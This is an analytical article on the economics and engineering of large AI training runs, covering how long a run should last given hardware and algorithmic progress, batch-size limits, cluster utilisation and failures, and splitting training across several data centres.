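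Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a buyer with a fixed budget at a time when the computing speed it could buy doubled every 18 months. Suppose a job would take N months on today's computer. If the buyer waits s months, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

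A month's delay shortens a long computation by more than a month, and a short one by less. The two effects balance when the computation takes 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. Anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For a longer job, the best delay in months is

s = 26 × ln(N/26)

After the best delay, the computation itself always takes 26 months, however large the job is.

In the paper's example, a job would take 41.2 months on today's hardware. The best delay is 12 months, which lets the job finish at month 38, about 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. The gain grows quickly with the size of the job. For a job that would take ten years today, the best delay is about 40 months and saves four and a half years.

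In *Simulations*, a paper on the pitfalls of simulating molecules, Frenkel (2012) reached the same limit by imagining a race between a research group that starts now and one that waits for a faster computer. He stressed that the limit applies to elapsed time, not processor time. Ten processors working for six months use five years of processor time but are still far below the limit. Bell's 1992 advice to wait for a cheaper teraflop was about the price of a machine, whereas this rule depends on how long the job takes.

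### Buying more machines instead of waiting

If a buyer can spend more and the job divides well, using more computers is a better way to finish early. The table shows this for the 41.2-month job, assuming that two computers finish it in half the time.

| Plan | Cost (one computer = 1) | Job finishes at month |
|---|---|---|
| One computer now | 1 | 41.2 |
| One computer after a year | 1 | 38.0 |
| Two computers now | 2 | 20.6 |
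| The same performance as those two, after a year | 1.26 | 32.6 |

With two computers, the job takes less than 26 months, so waiting can no longer make it finish sooner. Waiting still saves money, because the same performance costs 37% less after a year. Buying both computers now therefore costs 0.74 of one computer's price more than waiting a year, but gives the answer a year earlier.

More machines don't help when each step of a job needs the result of the one before. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT published such a puzzle, which required about 80 trillion squarings in succession. According to *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a computer of the time could do about 3,000 a second, so it would have needed about 845 years. Rivest wanted the puzzle to last 35 years, which was realistic only for someone who kept moving the work to faster computers.

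MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on an ordinary PC processor. He finished on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). A second team started about three years after Fabrot but needed only two months of computing and finished 25 days after him.

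Fabrot was still right to start when he did, if ordinary PCs were his only option. Single processors were then improving by about 17% a year, and at that rate waiting helps only if a job would take more than 6.4 years. The second team caught up by using a programmable chip and a new squaring method, and nobody could have predicted either from the steady growth in PC speeds.

### The best length for a deadline

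An AI developer usually has a different aim, which is to train the best model it can by a certain date. If the deadline is T years away and the run starts after s years, the amount of work it can do is proportional to

e^(gs) × (T − s)

A training run that starts at time s and ends at a deadline T can do an amount of computation proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s), where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor in price-performance. The first factor is the speed of the hardware at the start, and the second is the time left to use it. The derivative with respect to s is e^(gs) × (g(T − s) − 1), which is zero when T − s = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, whatever the deadline. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, that is about 26 months.

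At the current growth factor of 1.49 a year, g is 0.40 and the best run length is 2.5 years. If the deadline is five years away, a developer who starts now gets five years of work at today's speed. One who waits 2.5 years buys hardware 2.7 times as fast and gets the equivalent of 6.8 years. One who waits four years gets the equivalent of 4.9 years.

A run can be shorter or longer than the best length and still do most of the work that the best run would. A run that lasts x times the best length does x × e^(1 − x) times as much work as the best run. This is 82% as much at half the best length and 74% at twice the best length.

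### Budgets and algorithms

In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to AI. In their simplest case, a developer with a fixed budget and deadline buys its own chips and uses them for the whole run. Algorithms stay the same, and hardware improves at a steady, predictable rate. They then dropped these assumptions in turn.

A rising budget is another reason to wait, because a developer who starts later can buy more chips. This growth compounds with the improvement in hardware. With budgets growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, the computing power a developer can afford grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, and the best length for a training run is 1/ln 5.2 years, or about seven months.

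That length is slightly too short, because 3.5 is the yearly growth factor for the cost of training runs, and some of that growth comes from runs getting longer. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year, the chip budget grows by a factor of only 2.5, and the best length is about nine months.

Algorithmic progress also favours a later start if the developer must choose the algorithm when the run begins. The table gives the 2022 results and the same calculations with newer rates. Algorithms improve by a factor of 1.7 a year in the first column and by a factor of 3 a year in the second, which is a later Epoch AI estimate.

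| What improves over time | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance and budget | 9.1 months | 7.3 months |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.0 months |
| All three | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| All three, adding chips during the run | 10.2 months | 6.1 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with better price-performance, the best length for a training run would be 11 months at the twofold rate and less than three months at the fiftyfold rate.

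But much of that progress may not be a reason to wait. The same article suggests that most of it may come from better training data, and that some algorithms save more compute in larger runs. Developers don't gain those larger savings by waiting, since they could have had them earlier by training a larger model. They also don't always have to start again to use better data, because they can add it in a later stage of training.

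Faster research would greatly shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a future in which AI systems do all AI research and algorithms become twice as efficient every month. At that rate, the best length would be about six weeks. The model starts with a 100-day run, so developers would have a strong reason to shorten their runs.

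### How long training runs last

Epoch AI later studied 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also updated its estimate of the longest worthwhile run to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continued, runs would reach that limit in May 2027, although the interval for the date extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

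On that trend, a leading run at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months. Runs whose lengths are known or estimated have been much shorter. Training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and in March 2025 Forethought still estimated that training a leading model took about three months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 needed 246 million H100-hours. xAI reports in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it had 200,000 GPUs in its Colossus cluster, so the training would have taken 51 days on all of them, or 102 days on half.

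Two developers published details of smaller runs in 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained the model behind MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), using 8,192 GPUs. It lost 51 hours to overhead, about 10% of the total, so the run must have taken about three weeks. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining took 23 days on up to 512 older chips.

These figures show no sign that runs have kept getting longer, but they are weak evidence about the largest models, whose developers have disclosed little since early 2025. If leading runs took three months in March 2025 and became 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach Epoch AI's limit in spring 2028, a year later than the central estimate.

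Larger clusters have made long runs less necessary. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimated that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, or about once every 31 hours. A developer can therefore train a model with far more compute than was used for GPT-4 and still finish in weeks.

Shortening a run also reduces its results by less than one might expect. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run ending on the same day still achieves two-thirds as much, after allowing for better hardware and algorithms. Starting later gives the developer more than five extra months to test its methods before committing to them.

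Technical failures used to be another reason to keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues point out that in 2022 Meta could not train its OPT model for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines, because so much hardware failed. In Microsoft AI's run, by contrast, repeating work lost to failures took only 6.5 hours.

### Adding chips during a run

In the simplest model, a developer cannot change its hardware after the run has started. In practice, developers regularly save a model's parameters and training state, and they can load both onto different chips. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes moving two small models to faster GPUs partway through training because time was running out. *EngGPT2* also describes increasing the number of GPUs during pretraining.

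Large developers can get new chips quickly enough to matter within a single training run. xAI built the first half of Colossus in 122 days and doubled it in another 92, about the length of GPT-4's training run. If xAI had started a 200-day run when the first half was ready and added the second half after 92 days, it would have done 54% more work than with the original chips alone.

A rising budget then stops being a reason to delay, because the developer can start with the money it has and buy more chips as the rest arrives. Sevilla and colleagues show that the best length returns to 1/g, where g is the growth rate of price-performance alone. At the current rate, that is 2.5 years. Algorithmic progress then becomes the main limit on run length. Epoch AI's later estimate of 8.6 months therefore includes hardware and algorithms but leaves out growing budgets.

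Algorithms are harder to replace during a training run than chips. A developer can change the training data or some settings midway, but switching to a very different model design usually means starting again. The limit on a run's length therefore depends on how much future progress will come from methods that a half-trained model can't use, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Chips that outlast the run

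The model also treats chips as worthless before and after the run they were bought for. This overstates the case for waiting, because a developer who buys early can use the chips for other work. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs stayed in use for the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release, far longer than any single run. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models use much of the research compute that doesn't go to final runs.

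Someone who rents chips pays for each one only while using it, and the hourly price tends to fall over time. If chips were always available and a job could be split perfectly among them, the cheapest plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number for a very short time. In practice, no cloud company could supply that many chips on demand, and the chips would spend too much of their time exchanging data.

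A developer with its own growing stock of chips falls between these two cases. Suppose its capacity grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's has. If a run uses a fixed share of the chips available at the start and cannot add any later, the same formula gives a best length of 1/ln 4 years, or 8.7 months. That is close to Epoch AI's figure, but for a different reason. A run that starts too early is limited to a share of a small cluster, when waiting would have given it the same share of a much larger one.

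*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written after a 2023 research programme with Epoch AI, tested the original model on 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within all but the shortest of the model's limits. But researchers did not seem to choose run lengths the way the model assumes. Their GPUs were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved their price-performance. Among runs of more than 10^20 FLOP, the average GPU age was three years.

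One reason is that new chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by another month usually brings no better hardware. Several researchers also said they couldn't plan around progress because it was too hard to predict.

Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that developers don't need to calculate the best length, because at any given time the model with the most compute will tend to come from whichever developer happened to be closest to that length. The formula therefore gives a rough upper limit for leading models, but it poorly predicts how long an ordinary run will last.

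### More chips when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer while the number and speed of chips keep growing as before, training compute will grow by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 3.6, doubling every 9.6 months instead of every 6.4.

To make up the difference, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by 2.6 each year instead of 1.69. At that rate, a run that uses 200,000 chips today would need about 1.35 million in two years, instead of about 570,000.

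| | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs keep getting longer | 338,000 | 571,000 | 965,000 |
| Runs stay the same length | 517,000 | 1,340,000 | 3,460,000 |

The compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold each year. If training runs stayed the same length, sustaining that growth would take 3.5 times as many chips each year, unless chip speed or utilisation improved faster. Developers would need still more chips if they shortened their runs to keep up with better algorithms.

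The cost of each run wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. If efficiency doesn't fall, a job that takes 100,000 chips six months would take 200,000 chips three months, which is the same number of chip-hours. But the developer needs twice as much power and network capacity at once, and must have other work ready for the chips when the run ends.

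## Where adding chips to one training run stops paying

Doubling the number of chips halves the time a training run takes only if each chip contributes as much per hour as before. As a cluster grows, though, its chips spend more of their time exchanging data, chip failures become more frequent, and the model may need more training data to reach the same quality.

### How developers divide a run

Each training step updates the model's parameters using one batch of examples. Steps have to run one after another because each needs the parameters from the step before. The model's layers also have to run in order, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. Developers therefore look for work to divide within a single step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do this.

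| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Different examples | Gradients for the parameters | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of every layer | Partial results, which they add together | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different layers | Each token's results so far | Each time a token reaches the next group of layers, and again on the way back |
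| Expert parallelism | Different experts | Each token's results so far | At almost every layer, in both directions |

Experts are alternative versions of a layer. A model that has them sends each token to only one or a few, which saves arithmetic.

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work across chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), eight chips shared each layer, sixteen of these groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines each held a copy of the model.

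Exchanging gradients took much less time than arithmetic in this arrangement. Each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters and had to receive roughly two numbers per parameter at each step, or 13 gigabytes at two bytes a number. A link of 50 gigabytes a second, typical for an H100 cluster, carries that in a quarter of a second, while the arithmetic in each step took about six seconds. By contrast, Coates and colleagues in 2013 had eight seconds of copying for half a second of arithmetic.

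Tensor parallelism demands more from the network, because a chip often has to stop computing completely until the other chips' partial results arrive. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that Meta therefore kept Llama 4's tensor traffic on the fastest links. Chips can send some of the pipeline traffic and almost all of the gradients while they calculate something else.

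Pipelines have a different weakness. The last group of chips has nothing to do until the first examples reach it, and the first group later waits for gradients to come back. With P groups and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a share of the time equal to

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 8,192 chips, each copy of the model received 32 text sequences per step. With 16,384 chips and the same batch, each copy received 16. If each sequence were one piece, a simple schedule would have left the chips idle 32% of the time in the smaller cluster and 48% in the larger one. Better schedules eliminate most of this idle time. Meta measured 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip on the smaller cluster and 400 trillion on the larger, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast.

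### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives each chip more computation to do between messages to other chips, but it shortens the run only if the model then needs fewer training steps.

The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. When the batch is small, chance differences between examples dominate the estimate, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. Once the estimate is nearly exact, adding more examples barely improves the step.

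McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given performance:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which would require very large batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require very small ones. A run at the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, needs 2S_min steps and 2E_min examples.

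Because E is the batch size B times S, the relation becomes S = S_min + E_min/B, which is a form of Amdahl's law. If the number of chips grows with the batch so that every step takes equally long, S_min is the serial part of the job and the chips share the rest. The table starts from a run with 1,000 chips and a tenth of the critical batch size.

| Batch (critical = 1) | Chips | Steps (minimum = 1) | Examples (minimum = 1) | Speedup | Chip-hours (first row = 1) |
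|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Going from 5,000 to 20,000 chips halves the training time and doubles the number of examples processed. A developer who buys the chips pays four times as much to train twice as fast, but can use them for other work after half the time. A developer who rents them pays twice as much. Starting from 10,000 chips, adding more can at most halve the training time, however many are added.

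Utilisation figures don't show this waste. All 100,000 chips in the last row could be fully busy, but most of their work goes into making an already accurate gradient slightly more accurate.

### How far batches can grow

McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks and found useful batch sizes ranging from tens of thousands of images to millions of moments in the video game Dota 2. Later research has focused on language models and on whether the critical batch size grows with the model or with the data.

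Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With the amount of data fixed, a model ten times as large could use batches only about 20% larger. Ten times as much data allowed batches about three times as large. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used different models and training methods and found almost the same growth, roughly the square root of the amount of data. This agreement is good evidence for the trend, but the two groups' batch sizes are not directly comparable because they use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues use the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than the ideal, while *Power Lines* uses the one at which it needs twice as much. Under McCandlish's relation, the first is about a fifth of the second.

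Extending Zhang and colleagues' formula to a run on 15 trillion tokens gives a threshold of about 36 million tokens per batch, over twice the 16 million that Meta used for Llama 3. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest runs by Zhang and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size, the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, changes during a run. They took saved versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. If it does stop rising, longer runs will gain less than the square-root rule predicts. But the test may explain some of the levelling, because a batch of 34 million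 tokens leaves only about 60 steps to recover from the change in batch size.

A developer can use this pattern by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice during a run and got a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. They also found that McCandlish and colleagues' quick estimate, which is based on how much the gradient varies between examples, was several orders of magnitude too low for these models.

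The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into new parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that an optimizer called Muon kept working well at much larger batch sizes than AdamW, the usual choice. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers and found that SOAP did best with batches of up to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million. In another test, making the batch sixteen times as large partway through training made the model worse. Keeping small-batch updates for 768 of about 85 million independent directions of change removed 35% to 59.5% of the damage. Larger batches may therefore become usable if optimizers treat those few directions separately.

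Developers who want to finish training sooner can also train a smaller model on more data, since more data allows larger batches. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch tests, models with 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters trained on 20, on both time and total compute.

### When chips wait for data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could become before data movement seriously slowed it down. They used a simulation because an experiment would have needed millions of GPUs.

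Splitting a training run across more chips cuts its matrices into smaller pieces, which require more data movement for each calculation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but involves only 3 million numbers, counting the result. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip does half as much arithmetic for each number it moves. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with about 900 rows and columns to avoid being limited by the speed of its memory. The links between servers are much slower, so each server of eight H100s has to hold a piece of the layer about 26,000 numbers wide.

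A larger run has more parameters and more data, but part of the extra work is more layers and more steps, which must run in order. If the run must still finish in three months, the developer has to split each layer and each batch into smaller pieces. The table shows the largest run possible before utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run |
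|---|---|
| Ordinary servers of eight chips | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Fast links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

The last three rows are hypothetical. The first of these is about 40 times the size of the largest run on public record and would need about 6 million H100s at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimates of building costs put that cluster at over $200 billion, so a developer may run out of money at about the same point.

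Adding chips still helps beyond this limit, but much less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation would fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would train the model only 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast.

Delays eventually limit the size of a training run, however many chips it uses. A matrix multiplication and the message that follows it take about 9 microseconds, even if the matrices are tiny. A model with 100 layers has to do at least 400 multiplications in a row for each step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters and needs 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Cost would become prohibitive well before a run reached that size. At September 2024 rental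 prices, even 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

These limits are rough because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch quadruples the largest efficient run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's more optimistic estimate is close to the cube root, which would raise the first limit in the table to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. If data and parameters grow together, the square-root rule for data implies that the critical batch size grows with roughly the fourth root of compute. That is between the two assumptions, so 2 × 10^28 FLOP is probably too low unless batches level off as Merrill and colleagues found. On the other hand, the simulation assumed that chips never fail.

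### Utilisation on real clusters

Public measurements so far show no steady decline in utilisation as clusters grow. The figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, *MLSYSIM* (2026), *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The last row is calculated from a measured speed of 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

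| Cluster | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 6,144 | 46% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 8,192 | 43% |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 41% |
| Meta, short test | 98,304 | about 45% |

Meta's largest cluster did so well partly because it had a larger job, training a model with several trillion parameters, so each chip still had plenty of arithmetic to do between messages. This is Gustafson's case, in which the problem grows with the machine. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), the batch was instead fixed at 32 examples, and utilisation fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32, so sixteen times as many servers were at most six times as fast.

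A cluster of 100,000 chips also needs several buildings. In Meta's network, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. For its test, Meta spread twelve complete copies of the model over four buildings, with each copy on 8,192 chips. It kept the chips of each copy close together, so only gradients travelled between buildings. Si and colleagues report that Llama 4's training steps were up to 12% shorter with Meta's communication software than with Nvidia's.

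### How often a run stops

Most large runs need every chip at once. When one fails, all the others stop, load the last saved version of the model and resume from there. If each chip fails at the same average rate, using ten times as many chips cuts the average time between interruptions to a tenth.

The table applies this to four clusters. The first two use figures from the 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and Salpekar and colleagues report the interruption rate for Meta's later runs on about 32,000 chips.

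| Cluster | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption | Time with ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 4 to 7 | 8 to 17 hours |
| Meta, OPT | 992 | 8 hours | 1 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 6 | 19 minutes |
| Meta, later runs | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 10 | 16 minutes |

Meta's hardware became more dependable, so doubling the cluster after Llama 3 made interruptions only slightly more frequent. Recovery improved even more. According to the survey, OPT lost 56% of its time to failures, while Llama 3 lost less than 10% on a cluster sixteen times as large. The later runs lost 3% to 5%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a similar result, with 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

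Meta expects to lose much more time to failures at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave as few as 8 useful minutes out of 18, or 44%. Restarts take longer on larger clusters. For example, connecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds.

On these figures, adding chips could even slow the run down. If restarts always take 10 minutes and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips N, the useful share of the time is 1 − N/180,000. Total output, which is N times that share, peaks at 90,000 chips. This assumes that failures continue at the same rate during restarts. If they happen only while the model is training, adding chips never reduces output, but doubling the cluster from 50,000 to 100,000 chips makes training only 1.6 times as fast.

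The 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. At the failure rate Meta measured with 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes and, with a full restart each time, would spend 80% of its time on useful work. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One remedy is to let the other copies of the model continue when one fails. The failed copy restarts, fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins. In the test with 98,304 chips, the whole cluster stopped for about three minutes per failure. If a repair took ten minutes, the cluster would run with eleven of its twelve copies for the other seven, and useful time would rise from 44% to 80%. With one failure every 50 minutes, useful time would be 93%.

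The evidence for this method is promising but limited. Meta ran the full-size test once, briefly, and deliberately shut down one copy. It checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, where even frequent failures did no lasting harm.

Even larger clusters may need redundant computation so that losing a server does not stop the run. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 600,000 GPUs that process some of the data more than once. Training took 40% to 50% less time than with simple duplication of the work. But the method multiplied the computation by two to three, so 600,000 chips would do the useful work of 200,000 to 300,000.

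A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without stopping the run or giving a warning, much as bad memory corrupted Google's search index in 2000. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's later runs, wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

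### Building a larger component

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by building a cluster from fewer, larger components. Nvidia's 72-chip rack does this by connecting its chips with links nine times as fast as those between racks. For tensor parallelism, the whole rack can work almost like one processor.

If Meta had trained Llama 3 on such racks and split each layer among 64 chips instead of eight, the same 16,384 chips would have held 16 copies of the model instead of 128. Each copy would have received eight times as many examples from the same batch, leaving fewer gaps in the pipeline. Alternatively, Meta could have used a smaller batch. Splitting each layer among more chips also creates more tensor traffic, which the faster links would have to carry.

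If the racks contained H100s, their largest efficient training run should lie between the 2 × 10^28 FLOP of ordinary servers and the 4 × 10^29 FLOP of a cluster with fast links everywhere. In newer chips, faster arithmetic offsets part of that gain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found a slightly lower limit for H100s than for the older A100s, because arithmetic speed had tripled while network speed had only doubled. Similarly, the B300 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but only twice the network speed between racks.

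Chip designers are also moving communication off the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. On an H100, Nvidia's software for combining gradients occupies 4 of the chip's 132 processing units. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's MTIA 300 chip, which has network hardware in the same package and separate engines that handle messages while the rest of the chip keeps calculating.

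Bernstein estimates that a 72-chip rack costs less per H100-equivalent than a single H100 did in 2025. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the rack's size, because the rack also has newer chips, which would have been better value in ordinary servers too. A buyer could justify paying a third more per chip if the rack's faster links raised utilisation from 30% to 40%. But Meta already reached about 45% on 98,304 chips in eight-chip servers, so bigger racks may offer little gain for very large models at that scale.

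Manufacturers normally cut a wafer, a round slice of silicon, into many separate chips. The company Cerebras instead keeps most of the wafer in one piece and uses it as a single, much larger processor, so messages that would otherwise travel through cables stay on the silicon. Cerebras has trained open language models on a cluster of these wafers.

A machine with fewer, faster processors could save money by using smaller batches. In the earlier table, a run at a tenth of the critical batch size needs 45% fewer examples than one at the critical size. To finish in the same time, the machine would have to complete each step 5.5 times as fast. If it could, a buyer could pay up to 1.8 times as much per unit of computing without spending more on the run. Bergsma and colleagues work at Cerebras, but they measured batch sizes, not the price or speed of the company's machines, so their results don't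 show whether its wafers are fast and cheap enough.

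## Training one model across several data centres

A developer can train a single model on connected clusters at several sites instead of enlarging one cluster. The main reason to do this is that a single site may not have enough electric power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a forecast by Epoch AI that, if trends continued, the leading cluster of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought developers could probably find the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the largest training jobs are quickly outgrowing both the power and the space of a single facility.

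Spare power exists, but it is scattered. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites a gas plant in Maryland that runs only during peak demand and has about 800 megawatts to spare. American utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt after they have built new power lines for it, so they may prefer several smaller customers, who are easier to replace.

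A developer who splits a training run across data centres has to pay for long-distance network links and for separate cooling, electrical equipment and staff at each site. The chips may also have to wait for data from other sites.

### The communication sum

The simplest method is data parallelism, which puts a complete copy of the model at each site. The sites combine their gradients at every step, so the result is the same as training in one place.

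Suppose Meta had split the training of Llama 3 405B evenly between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. At each step, each site would send 405 billion numbers to the other, one for each parameter. At two bytes a number, that is 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits, in each direction. The arithmetic for each step took about six seconds, and the table assumes that the chips are idle while the data moves.

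| Link speed (billion bits per second) | Time to exchange gradients | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 minutes | 99% |
| 400 | 16 seconds | 73% |
| 6,000 | 1.1 seconds | 15% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 seconds | 5% |

The distance itself adds little delay, because light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, compared with six seconds for a training step. Exchanging data while the arithmetic runs, as developers do within a single site, would reduce the time lost.

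### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out whether this method could support a 10-gigawatt training run. Its design links 23 sites in the eastern United States in a ring, using 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

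The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient is 144 terabytes. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI wanted communication to add at most 5% to each step, or about 0.24 seconds. That requires links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Sending the data would take 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring of data centres.

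Such links turn out to be cheap compared with everything else:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data centre buildings | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The network costs seem incomplete, because they leave out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for each channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, which is much more than the cost of the fibre and switches but less than 2% of the total.

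The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI extrapolated it from the work of Bergsma and colleagues, and it is seventeen times the largest batch that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. With batches of DeepSeek's size, each step would take 0.27 seconds, and the sites would spend 45% of their time exchanging gradients.

If the batch can grow that large, splitting the run is worthwhile even when power is only moderately scarce. A cluster that lost 5% of its time over five years would lose three months of use. A developer who would have to wait more than three months longer for one large site is therefore better off with several smaller ones, before counting the extra engineering. Cheaper electricity alone is a poor reason to split a run. Electricity makes up only about 6% of the yearly cost of a large cluster, so halving its price would save 3%, which is less than the cost of the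 lost time.

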